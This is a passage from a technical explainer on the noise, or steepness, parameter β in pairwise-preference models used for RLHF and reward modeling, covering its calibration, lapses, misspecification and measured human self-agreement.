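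Ghosal and colleagues used four random reward functions with five queries each, and twenty answers are too few to estimate β precisely. If every query were a comparison with a gap of 1 and the true β were 2, the standard error would be about 0.7. A larger worry is whether the estimate carries over to the person's own values. Following somebody else's points table is a different task from deciding which of two essays is better, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that such calibration may be difficult in some settings. When they simulated people with systematic biases, the fitted β was nearly the same across reward functions for short-sighted people but varied more for people who overrate the chances of a good outcome.

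They also suggest that one could fit β without calibration by averaging over all the reward functions the person might have. This can give an estimate, but only because the prior sets the likely size of the rewards. If the prior's rewards were all twice as large, the estimate of β would be half as large.

Another method is to measure value in an outside unit. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example for the Swiss university's choice-modeling software, sets the weight on cost to −1, which puts values in Swiss francs. Suppose subscription A is better than B by an unknown $q$ francs and costs $x$ francs more, so the log-odds of choosing A are $\beta(q - x)$. If 73% of people choose A when it costs 5 francs more, and 27% when it costs 15 francs more, then

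$$\beta(q-5) = 1, \qquad \beta(q-15) = -1.$$

Subtracting gives β = 0.2 per franc, and so $q$ = 10 francs. This assumes that each extra franc matters equally. Measuring β per franc also makes it hard to compare between people, because a rich person who barely notices a franc will have a low β even if they are just as consistent as anyone else.

The price works here because it is a handicap of known size. Khorasani and colleagues prove a general result about such handicaps, which they call margins. Write the log-odds as $\beta(d - m)$, where $m$ is the known margin, and suppose we have three comparisons with a margin of 1 each. Since $d_{AB} + d_{BC} = d_{AC}$, the unknown gaps cancel:

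$$\beta(d_{AB}-1) + \beta(d_{BC}-1) - \beta(d_{AC}-1) = -\beta.$$

So the three log-odds determine β. If the margin between A and C were 2 instead of 1, the sum would be zero whatever β is, so it couldn't be used to estimate β. By the theorem, known margins identify β unless each response can be assigned a number such that every margin is the difference between the two responses' numbers. Margins of that kind could be absorbed into the responses' values.

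In Khorasani and colleagues' application, the margins come from raters who say how strongly they prefer a response. The developer decides how many points each grade of preference is worth, so β is in units the developer chose. They caution that the theorem doesn't justify a separate β for each prompt in their data, because most prompts have only one pair of responses. They train a network to predict the noise from features of the prompt, but don't claim that it recovers the raters' true noise.

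Response times can also help. In the drift-diffusion model from the previous section, choices and the average decision time together determine both the gap and the boundary, if we take the jitter as the unit.

### Relative steepness

Without outside information, the analyst has to choose a unit, usually by setting β to 1. This *normalisation* does not change the predictions, and the analyst can still compare steepness between people or tasks, provided that their values are the same.

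Suppose Ana chooses A over B 88% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time. Their log-odds are 2 and 1, so if Ana values each option as much as Ben does, her β is twice his. We can partly test this assumption with other pairs. If Ana's log-odds are twice Ben's on every pair, one set of values fits both. If the ratio changes from pair to pair, they have different tastes. But we can't tell from a constant ratio whether Ana makes fewer mistakes or cares twice as much about everything.

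Some researchers had argued that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is really variation in steepness, with all of a consumer's weights on price, quality and so on going up or down together. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues, 2010) introduced a model that allows both kinds of variation and tested it on ten datasets. The statistical question is whether the weights move together. If they do, the usual explanation, that some consumers choose more randomly, is still an interpretation.

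Different kinds of options can also have different steepness, as with the two long answers in the previous section. The *nested logit* model handles this by putting similar options into groups, called nests, each with its own steepness. Hess (2026), in *Nested logit*, shows that the analyst must fix exactly one steepness value, however many levels of nests there are, and can then estimate the others relative to it. The steepness of a nest with only one option can't be estimated, because there are no choices between options within it.

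### Why errors carry information

If raters never make mistakes, their choices reveal the order of the options but not the sizes of the gaps between them. For example, if people always choose A over B, B over C and A over C, values of 3, 2 and 1 fit perfectly, and so do values of 100, 2 and 1. Jeon and colleagues show that as β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a constraint that one reward is at least as large as another.

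We can measure the gap between two options only if some people vote for the worse one. If option A wins 3 votes out of 4, the estimated log-odds are log 3, or 1.1. If A wins 4 out of 4, the estimate is infinite. A prior makes it finite, but then the estimate mostly reflects the number of votes. With a uniform prior on the probability that A wins, the posterior mean of that probability is 5/6 after 4 wins out of 4, and 401/402 after 400 out of 400. The corresponding log-odds rise from 1.6 to 6.0, though the only difference is the number of people asked.

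Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) similarly argue in *Human irrationality* that people's systematic errors carry extra information about what they want, if we can model those errors correctly.

Whether we need the sizes of the gaps depends on how we use the values. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. This is right if a system generates ten responses and picks the one with the highest score. But a system needs the sizes of the gaps to weigh a safe, decent response against a gamble that could give an excellent or a terrible one. The RLHF objective also depends on them, because it trades reward against the KL penalty.

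### Training on labels that never disagree

DPO has the same problem of infinite estimates. If raters always prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implied reward gap grows. The best fit therefore makes the gap infinite and gives $y_l$ a probability of zero, for any positive KL coefficient κ. According to Sun and colleagues, Azar and colleagues warned in 2023 that DPO could overfit badly on such deterministic preferences.

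In typical training data, each pair of responses gets only one vote, so nearly every preference looks deterministic and, taken alone, would imply an infinite gap. A reward model can avoid this because it gives similar responses similar values. If the more detailed answer wins in 750 of a thousand similar pairs, the model can learn a gap of about 1.1 for all of them. Sun and colleagues prove that the learned gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of a numerical summary of the text and the training comes close enough to the best fit. Their proof assumes that the raters' noise is logistic with a β of 1. It shows that pooling similar pairs can make up for having few votes per pair, but pooling can't help if the raters really never disagree.

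A simpler remedy is to train as if a small share ε of the labels had gone the other way. The loss for a pair with $z = \beta d$ becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z),$$

which is smallest at $z = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With ε = 0.05, a unanimous pair gets log-odds of 2.9 instead of infinity. This stops the values from running away, but the 2.9 comes from the developer's choice of ε and not from the raters.

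### Lapses are a different kind of error

Low steepness mainly produces errors on close pairs, whereas a distracted rater or a slip of the mouse can produce an error on any pair. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model the two cases separately, using a lower β for the first and a lapse rate for the second.

With a lapse rate of 10%, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, the choice probability is

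$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(\beta d) + 0.05.$$

Suppose the true β is 1 and an analyst who knows the gaps ignores the lapses. The apparent steepness is the observed log-odds divided by the gap:

| Gap $d$ | Without lapses | With 10% lapses | Apparent β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 61% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 0.66 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 0.48 |

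If the data contain equal numbers of votes at gaps of 1, 2 and 4, the best single β is about 0.75. The fitted curve is too flat and has the wrong shape. It predicts that people will choose the better option 68% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% of the time at a gap of 4, but the actual rates are 71% and 93%. Predictions that are too low for close pairs and too high for lopsided ones are a reason to suspect lapses.

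Unlike β, the lapse rate is a probability and has no unit, so it can be estimated from comparisons alone. Suppose A leads B by 2, B leads C by 2, and β is 1. With 10% lapses, the odds that A beats B and that B beats C are each 5.4 to 1, so under the multiplication rule A should beat C 97% of the time. The table gives 93% for a gap of 4. The lapse rate can be calculated from this shortfall if nothing else affects the curve's shape, but differences in taste between raters could also affect it.

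Close pairs don help identify careless raters, because when careful people split evenly between two answers, a random click looks the same as a considered judgement. Liu and colleagues therefore check annotators with *golden questions*, which have clear answers but look like the rest of the task. They use the pairs for which an existing reward model's prediction is closest to certain. A rater with a 10% lapse rate gets each golden question wrong about 5% of the time, so they have a 64% chance of missing at least one of twenty.

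Liu and colleagues tried this with 90 annotators. Those who got every golden question right were also more accurate on the other questions, and the difference was larger than with the usual attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. People can easily spot such an instruction and follow it while rushing through everything else. However, golden questions are chosen because a reward model is sure of the answer, so someone with unusual tastes can fail one even when paying attention.

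### Which comparisons tell us the most

We can calculate how much a single vote tells us about the gap or the steepness using *Fisher information*. This is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, and with many votes, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the total information. Write $z = \beta d$ and $p = \sigma(z)$. The slope with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ if A wins and $-p$ if B wins, so its average square is

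$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) = \sigma'(z).$$

If we know β and want to estimate the gap $d$, we multiply the information about $z = \beta d$ by $(dz/dd)^2 = \beta^2$, which gives $\beta^2\sigma'(\beta d)$. This is largest when the gap is zero, so the most informative pairs are the ones people find hardest to decide.

If we know the gap and want β, we multiply by $d^2$ instead:

$$d^2\,\sigma'(\beta d) = \frac{z^2\sigma'(z)}{\beta^2}.$$

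A pair with no gap gives no information about β, because people choose each option half the time whatever β is, and a pair with a huge gap gives almost none, because almost everyone chooses the better option. The information from a pair is proportional to $z^2\sigma'(z)$, where $z$ is β times the gap. Setting the derivative to zero gives $z\tanh(z/2) = 2$, so the most informative pair has $z$ of about 2.4, where people choose the better option 92% of the time.

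| Better option wins | $\beta d$ | Information about the gap, share of maximum | Information about β, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 94% | 13% |
| 73% | 1 | 79% | 45% |
| 88% | 2 | 42% | 96% |
| 92% | 2.4 | 31% | 100% |
| 98% | 4 | 7% | 64% |
| 99.8% | 6 | 1% | 20% |

Even with the best pairs, measuring β to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 230 votes. With a known lapse rate of 10%, the best pairs are those with $\beta d$ of about 2, which people decide correctly 84% of the time, and the same precision takes about 1.6 times as many votes. The experimenter needs a rough idea of β to choose the best pairs, so it makes sense to start with a range of gaps and narrow it down.

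Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about estimating the gaps themselves. Their error bound contains a factor of $1/(p(1-p))$, so it grows rapidly for lopsided pairs, and they recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. But they also recommend comparing responses to different prompts, because the gaps are then larger on average and raters label more of the pairs correctly.

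Both recommendations make sense, but for different goals. If the values of responses to a prompt follow a normal curve with standard deviation $s$, the share of correct labels depends only on $\beta s$. It is about 73% when $\beta s$ is 1 and 83% when it is 2. (Sun and colleagues give 67.5% for the first case, which follows if the gap between two responses has a variance of $s^2$ instead of $2s^2$.) Wider gaps raise this share just as better raters do. But a label that everyone could have predicted is nearly always correct and provides very little information about the gap.

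## What goes wrong when the assumed steepness is wrong?

Comparisons determine only the product βd, so anyone who fits a Bradley-Terry model has to assume a steepness, and the assumption will usually be wrong. An error that is the same for every comparison matters little, but one that varies between comparisons can put the options in the wrong order.

### The same error in every comparison

Write $\hat\beta$ for the assumed steepness and $\hat d$ for the fitted gap. With enough votes the fit reproduces the observed log-odds, so $\hat\beta\hat d = \beta d$ and

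$$\hat d = \frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\,d.$$

If the true β is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, every fitted gap is twice as large as it should be. The ranking and the predicted choices are still right, so the error doesn't matter for a leaderboard.

In RLHF the size of the gaps does matter. From the formula for the optimal policy, the log-ratio between two responses to the same prompt shifts by

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} = \frac{\hat d}{\kappa} = \frac{1}{\hat\beta\kappa}\times(\text{log-odds of preferring A}).$$

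With the usual assumption that $\hat\beta = 1$, the shift is 1/κ times the log-odds. Suppose 75% of people prefer A, and the starting policy produces A and B equally often. With κ = 1, the trained policy produces A three times as often as B, which matches the 75–25 split in people's preferences. With κ = 0.1, the odds become $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. Either assuming a steepness of 2 instead of 1 or doubling κ to 0.2 reduces the odds to $3^5$, or 243 to 1.

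A shared error in β therefore acts exactly like a change in κ. In DPO the two can't be told apart, because writing the steepness into the loss replaces κ with $\hat\beta\kappa$ everywhere. A developer who tunes κ by looking at the trained model's output will correct for the error without noticing it. The error has no effect if the developer limits the KL divergence directly, because doubling all rewards doesn't change which policy has the highest reward within a fixed limit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses such a limit in its main formulation.

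An error in the assumed steepness β matters if the developer copies κ from another project. Aouad and colleagues describe how true reward rises as the policy moves away from its starting point, then levels off or falls, because the reward model is an imperfect proxy. Underestimating β inflates the fitted reward gaps and moves the policy further from its starting point, possibly past the point where true reward peaks. Overestimating β leaves the policy too close to where it started.

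People's true steepness has a smaller role in this analysis than one might expect. In a simplified setting where true rewards follow a normal curve with standard deviation $s$, Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. This limit is the same for noisy and noiseless votes. Noise affects how close a developer can get to it with a finite number of comparisons.

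### Errors that differ between comparisons

Suppose people have compared responses A and C only with a third response, R. A is better than R by 1, and C is better than R by 0.5. But A is a long technical answer that people find hard to judge, with a β of 0.5, while C is short and has a β of 2. People prefer A to R 62% of the time and C to R 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes a β of 1 for both comparisons will place A 0.5 above R and C 1 above R, and wrongly conclude that C is better than A.

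More votes of the same kind make the analyst more certain of the wrong order, and changing κ can't correct it. The order is wrong because the analyst treated 62% and 73% as measurements on the same scale, even though each comparison on its own favored the better option.

Differences between people can do the same damage if they judge different pairs, for example if hasty raters get the technical answers. If a rater with a β of 2 and one with a β of 0.5 vote equally often on every pair, the fit still ranks the answers correctly, because the pooled share of votes rises with the gap. But it compresses the large gaps, since the pooled log-odds are 1.11 at a gap of 1 and only 2.76 at a gap of 4.

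### What happens in experiments with known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues studied the problem with several kinds of feedback. In their main experiments, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid of colored squares, and a reward function assigns points to each of four colors. A person can compare two paths, demonstrate a path, or watch the robot's planned path and choose where to stop it. The robot starts with a uniform prior over 1,000 possible reward functions and updates it with Bayes' rule after five answers.

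They compared three assumptions about the steepness, β. The *default* sets β to 1, the *oracle* uses the simulated person's true β, and the *fitted* assumption estimates it with the calibration task from the previous section. They measured success by *regret*, which is 0 if the robot does as well as if it knew the true reward and 1 if it does no better than a random policy.

With simulated people who followed the logistic model, the fitted version did about as well as the oracle. It clearly beat the default of 1 when people were so noisy that the default overestimated their β. When the default underestimated β, regret hardly changed. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

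They support this advice with three propositions:

1. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes.
2. The robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.
3. If the person picks a worse option, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The third is the most important. Suppose a person picks the worse of two paths whose true rewards differ by 1. If the robot assumes a β of 1, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward, so the mistake is unsurprising. If it assumes a β of 5, the probability is 0.7%, and a single mistake can make the robot nearly rule out the true reward. The proof of the second proposition covers the two extremes of β. At a β of 0 the robot learns nothing, and as β goes to infinity it keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was best.

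The first proposition is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 0.8 for a red square and 0.6 for a blue one, and a perfect chooser picks a path with one red square over a path with one blue square. A reward of 0.71 for red and −0.71 for blue makes that choice more probable at any positive, finite β, because the gap between the two paths is about 1.4 instead of 0.2. The published proof omits the denominator of the choice probability, which is where the difference arises. A weaker claim does hold. When the person makes no mistakes, the true reward never makes the observed choice less likely than the alternative, so the choice cannot be strong evidence against the true reward at any assumed β.

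The asymmetry also depends on how Ghosal and colleagues set up the inference. In each of their reward functions, the squares of the four colors' points add up to 1, so the robot can't make up for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, as an unrestricted maximum-likelihood fit would. A wrong β instead changes how much weight the robot gives each answer. For a small assumed β, the log-likelihood of an answer is roughly $-\log 2 + \hat\beta d/2$, so the robot adds up the gaps in favor of the chosen paths, and a mistake counts no more than any other answer. For a large assumed β, a correct answer adds almost nothing to the log-likelihood and a mistake subtracts about $\hat\beta|d|$, so mistakes have the most influence on which reward function the robot infers.

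The effect of a wrong β also depends on how error is measured. When the default underestimated β, the squared error in the color points rose even though regret didn't. This makes sense because an underconfident robot's average guess of the points is too close to zero but can still rank the paths correctly.

The advice to guess low therefore applies to Bayesian inference with rewards of limited size. In an RLHF pipeline that fits the values freely and takes κ as given, a low guess is the less cautious choice. Real reward models probably fall between the two, since short training runs and penalties on large weights also limit the size of their rewards.

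### Biased people and real people

Ghosal and colleagues also measured regret for simulated people with systematic biases. One group was short-sighted, and another paid attention mainly to the most intense moments of a path. When they combined these two biases in demonstrations, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted comparisons, but not significantly with short-sighted decisions about when to stop the robot. It made no difference for people who overestimate the chance of a good outcome.

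The steepness also matters when the robot can choose what kind of feedback to ask for. At a low β, a comparison can be more informative than a demonstration, even if people are equally noisy at both. A demonstrator can end up on any of many uninformative paths, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two paths, both informative. In one simulation, people had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for both did badly, mainly because it chose the wrong questions. When the robot overestimated every β and demonstrations were the most reliable feedback, misreading the answers did more harm than choosing the wrong questions.

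In a small test with real people, seven participants gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrating hard by running the grid at six steps a second and letting the marker keep sliding if the participant didn't press a key. For each reward function, they fitted β on the other four.

| Feedback | Difference between fitted and default β |
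|---|---|
| Demonstrations | fitted better, p = 0.02 |
| Comparisons | not significant, p = 0.34 |
| Robot chooses between the two | fitted better, p = 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so there was little for a fitted β to improve. The study has 35 trials but only seven people, and if the test treats the trials as independent, as the error bars do, the p-values are too small. Participants also worked from a points table rather than their own tastes. Human data therefore provide only weak evidence that fitting one overall β helps for ordinary pairwise choice. The evidence is better for setting β separately when people give feedback of very different quality.

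### One steepness per person

If raters differ in steepness, one remedy is to estimate it for each of them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this for votes on language models in *am-ELO*. They write the probability that voter $k$ prefers A as $\sigma(\beta_k d)$ and fit the models' values and each voter's steepness $\beta_k$ together by maximum likelihood.

The model needs a constraint to fix its unit, and requiring the steepness values to add up to 1 provides one. This constraint also fixes the direction of the ranking. Reversing the sign of every value and every steepness leaves all the predictions unchanged, so without the constraint the fit can return the ranking upside down. In five runs from random starting points, an unconstrained version produced one order twice and the reverse order three times. The constraint amounts to assuming that most voters tend to choose the better item.

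Liu and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes from April to June 2023. After they removed voters with fewer than 50 votes, 42 people and 4,321 votes on 20 models remained. Fitting a separate steepness for each person raised the *AUC*, the chance that the predictions rank a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, from 0.750 to 0.758, with a reported spread of about 0.007 on each figure. The gain is small, but each person cast only about 103 votes on average. Even if all of those votes had been on the most informative pairs and the models' values had been known, each person's steepness would have had a standard error of about 15%.

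The method did much better when Liu and colleagues corrupted some voters' choices. It cut inconsistencies in the ranking to about 30% of their level under a common steepness. Flagging everyone with a negative steepness as corrupted scored about 90% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. But this corruption was easier to spot than ordinary carelessness. Even in the "random" condition, a win for A always became a tie or a win for B, so these voters systematically opposed their original choices. Someone who actually clicks at random has a steepness near zero, so the estimate would be positive, and escape the flag, about half the time.

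A low $\beta_k$ can also come from unusual taste. If most voters like detailed answers, a careful voter who always prefers short ones will look noisy or even perverse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mainly captures discrimination and agreement with other voters. Weighting votes by it moves the ranking towards the majority's taste, which may or may not be the goal.

### One steepness per answer

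A single person can also be reliable on one question and easily misled on the next. Earlier work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) varies β with a rater's expertise. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) go further and give every recorded choice its own β.

A language model first estimates the probability $D$ that a recorded choice reflects a cognitive bias. The steepness is then

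$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k(t - D)\big),$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how abruptly β falls around it. On their larger dataset they used $t = 0.4$ and $k = 30$, so β drops from 0.95 when $D$ is 0.3 to 0.05 when $D$ is 0.5. The estimate concerns the chosen response and not just the question. If a question invites a bias but the rater avoids it, the choice keeps a high β.

Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one with 205 questions on eight biases and another with about 30,000 questions on thirty biases, of which they kept twenty-nine. One such bias is the *conjunction fallacy*, for example judging a woman more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a biased one. They then constructed the labels themselves instead of having people vote, by default recording three choices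 of the biased answer for every choice of the correct one.

They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model gave the correct answer:

| Training | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Fixed or random β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| β set for each choice | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The improvement over fixed β was statistically significant on both datasets, but the improvement over the untrained model wasn't significant on the smaller one, which had only 21 test questions. On the larger dataset, with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, accuracy was 82.7% with individual β and 47.9% with a fixed β of 1. With five biased labels for each correct one, accuracy fell to 53.5% and 1.8%, respectively.

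Fixed β predictably failed at every value tested. If three labels out of four favor the wrong answer, a shared β changes only the size of the fitted gap, not its direction. A random β doesn't help either, because it is unrelated to which labels are wrong. If the gap starts at zero, each label pulls on it with a strength of β/2, so the one correct label can outweigh the three biased ones only if their β is less than a third of the correct label's.

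The information about which answer is correct therefore comes from the language model that judges the choices. On the larger dataset, this judge was a 7-billion-parameter model. It identified the more biased response in 82% of pairs, after Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct it where it had the direction backwards. The trained model improved on fixed β by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate.

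The experiment shows that a reward model can recover from labels that are mostly wrong in a known way, given a good judge. It doesn't show how often real raters' choices are wrong in this way, or whether a judge could recognize them without the clear right answers these datasets provide. Where there is no right answer, the method risks overruling people who meant what they said. Horter and colleagues also raise this danger of paternalism.

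### Does a lower β reduce a choice's influence?

Horter and colleagues describe β as a weight that reduces the influence of suspect choices. But in the loss they list for the reward model, β is inside the logistic function:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\beta d),$$

where $d$ is now the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The pull of a choice on the reward gap is the size of the slope,

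$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial d}\right| = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta d).$$

An ordinary weight $w$ would multiply the loss from outside and give a pull of $w\,\sigma(-d)$. The two behave differently as the gap grows:

| Current gap $d$ | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 1, weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.245 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.004 |

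At the start of training, when the gap is near zero, lowering β to 0.25 cuts the pull to a quarter, just as a weight would. It also greatly reduces the pull of a choice that contradicts what the reward model has learned, as in the first row. But once the gap favors the chosen option by more than about 2.3, the lower β makes the pull stronger. At a gap of 4, the pull is 0.067 instead of 0.018.

A low β means that raters are noisy, so if they still pick A over B three times out of four, A must be much better than B. With a β of 0.25, the best-fitting gap is (log 3)/0.25, or about 4.4, compared with 1.1 for a β of 1. Lowering β for every vote on a pair therefore widens the estimated gap without weakening the evidence for it. This is correct if the raters really are noisy, but it is the opposite of what a developer wants if the votes are biased.

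Horter and colleagues' method avoids most of this problem because it pushes β close to zero for suspect choices. The pull can never exceed β, so a choice with a β of 0.05 has little effect at any gap. For moderate doubts, it is safer to discount a choice with a weight outside the logarithm than with a lower β.

### Is the order of the rewards enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and that predicting the exact share of votes is a harder task than developers need to solve. If they are right, a shared error in β would do no harm, because it leaves the order intact.

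One proposed method is simpler and drops the Bradley-Terry formula. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict, from each response alone, whether that response won or lost its comparison, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. If all responses face similar opponents, better ones win more often, so the rewards rank them correctly, but the gaps between rewards needn't match the true gaps.

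In over 12,000 training runs with six language models, they compared this method with Bradley-Terry reward models. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with artificial logistic noise that made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. To test each reward model, they generated 500 responses to each prompt and kept the one it scored highest. The classifiers generally did better, although the Bradley-Terry models outperformed them when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

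Picking the best of 500 responses uses only their order, so this test can't reveal any harm from distorted gaps. Sun and colleagues chose it partly because repeating reinforcement learning for every run would have taken too much compute. KL-regularized training is sensitive to the gaps. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the starting policy produces them equally often. With κ = 1, the trained policy produces them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Cubing the rewards to 0, 1 and 8 keeps their order, but the policy then produces the best response more than 99.8% of the time. Raising κ to 4 restores the original ratio of best to worst responses, but the policy produces the middle one only 13% of the time instead of 24%. Changing κ can correct a shared error in β but not a distortion like this.

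The order itself can also be wrong when the argument's assumptions fail. Sun and colleagues assume that raters are correct at least half the time and that their accuracy depends only on the size of the gap. Most of the labels that Horter and colleagues constructed favor the worse answer, which violates the first assumption. The example with responses A, C and R violates the second because the technical answer was harder to judge. The fitted order was wrong even though the majority was right in every comparison.

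## How noisy are people's comparisons?

The harm from a wrong steepness depends on how noisy people's choices are, but many published figures on noise measure something else. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, over up to ten sessions. One pair appeared in every session, and the answers split 53% to 47%. A Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled answers would give log-odds of 0.12, close to a coin flip. But most of the disagreement was between people who were each fairly consistent. On average, each person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.8.

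Researchers use the word "agreement" for three quantities. *Self-agreement* is how often a person gives the same answer when they see the same pair again. *Inter-annotator agreement* is how often two people give the same answer about a pair. *Accuracy* is how often a person gives the answer the experimenter already knows is right.

Only self-agreement is direct evidence of one person's steepness β. Inter-annotator agreement reflects both noise and differences in taste, and accuracy reflects both noise and systematic error. For example, someone who commits the conjunction fallacy every time has a self-agreement of 100% and an accuracy of zero.

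### From agreement to log-odds

Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability $p$ each time, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first. The two answers agree if both are A or both are B, so self-agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Taking $p$ as the probability of the more likely answer and solving for it gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If $a$ is 68%, then $\sqrt{2a-1}$ is 0.6, so $p$ is 0.80 and the log-odds are log 4, or about 1.4. Self-agreement is lower than $p$ because either of the two answers can be the less likely one.

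| Self-agreement | Chance of the usual answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 72% | 1.0 |
| 68% | 80% | 1.4 |
| 75% | 85% | 1.8 |
| 82% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 95% | 2.9 |

The log-odds are still the product βd, so a high self-agreement can mean a steep curve or well-separated options.

The conversion assumes that the pairs are about equally hard. Suppose a person flips a coin on 64% of the pairs and is certain about the other 36%. Their self-agreement is also 68%, but no pair has log-odds near 1.4, and the average chance of the usual answer is 68%, not the 80% that the conversion gives. Whenever pairs differ in difficulty, the conversion overstates this average.

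The formula also assumes that people don't remember their first answer. If someone recalls and repeats it on a fifth of the pairs, 68% agreement overall means only 60% agreement on the rest, where $p$ is 0.72. Changes of mind make the estimate of $p$ too low, because the formula treats every changed answer as noise. It also treats random clicks as noise, so any lapses lower the resulting log-odds.

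### The same texts and videos twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies chatbots that store facts about their users. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same answer preferred again | Chance of the usual answer | Log-odds |
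|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% | 0.9 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% | 1.7 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% | 1.4 |

The sample is very small. Even if we treat the 75 answers as independent, the 95% interval for overall self-agreement runs from about 57% to 78%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.8 to 1.9. The answers come from only ten people, so they aren't independent, and the true uncertainty is larger. If strong and weak preferences were equally consistent, a difference as large as the one in the table would occur about one time in six.

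Participants could also answer "about the same", and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure to agree. The published counts don't separate these moves from reversals. If 10 of the 24 failures were moves to "about the same", self-agreement among the definite answers would be 51 out of 65, or 78%, and the log-odds would be 2.0 instead of 1.4.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed a person's self-agreement. A perfect predictor would always name the person's usual answer, so it would be right with probability $p$. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences, and self-agreement on such pairs was 73.9%. If all the pairs are equally hard, $p$ is 85%, which is then the highest accuracy a model can reach. If they aren't, the limit is somewhere between 74% and 85%. The model may therefore still have room to improve.

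A second repeat test covered many more pairs but only one person. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) collected forced choices between clips from six video generators. One annotator, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer on 673 (89.7%). That corresponds to a 95% chance of giving the usual answer, or log-odds of 2.9. The sampling error is only about one percentage point, but the annotator helped to build the benchmark, and video clips may be easier to remember than text.

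The mean agreement between the study's seven annotators was much lower, at 66.9%. Putting that figure into the self-agreement formula would give log-odds of 1.3, less than half the co-author's value. The formula doesn't apply, because two people can have different probabilities. If one chooses A with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

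Two different explanations fit the 66.9%. All the annotators may be as consistent as the co-author, with any two of them leaning in opposite directions on about 29% of the pairs. Or another annotator may share all of the co-author's leanings but follow them only 69% of the time. The other annotators would have to repeat the task too to distinguish between these explanations.

How strongly people say they prefer an option isn't a reliable guide to noise either. One annotator in Inbasekar and colleagues' study called the chosen video "much better" in 5% of comparisons, and another did so in 63%. In a dataset of text comparisons, Khorasani and colleagues found that when some annotators stated a stronger preference, a held-out annotator was more likely to agree with them. They note that this could mean the value gap was larger or the judgement was less noisy.

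### Repeated moral choices

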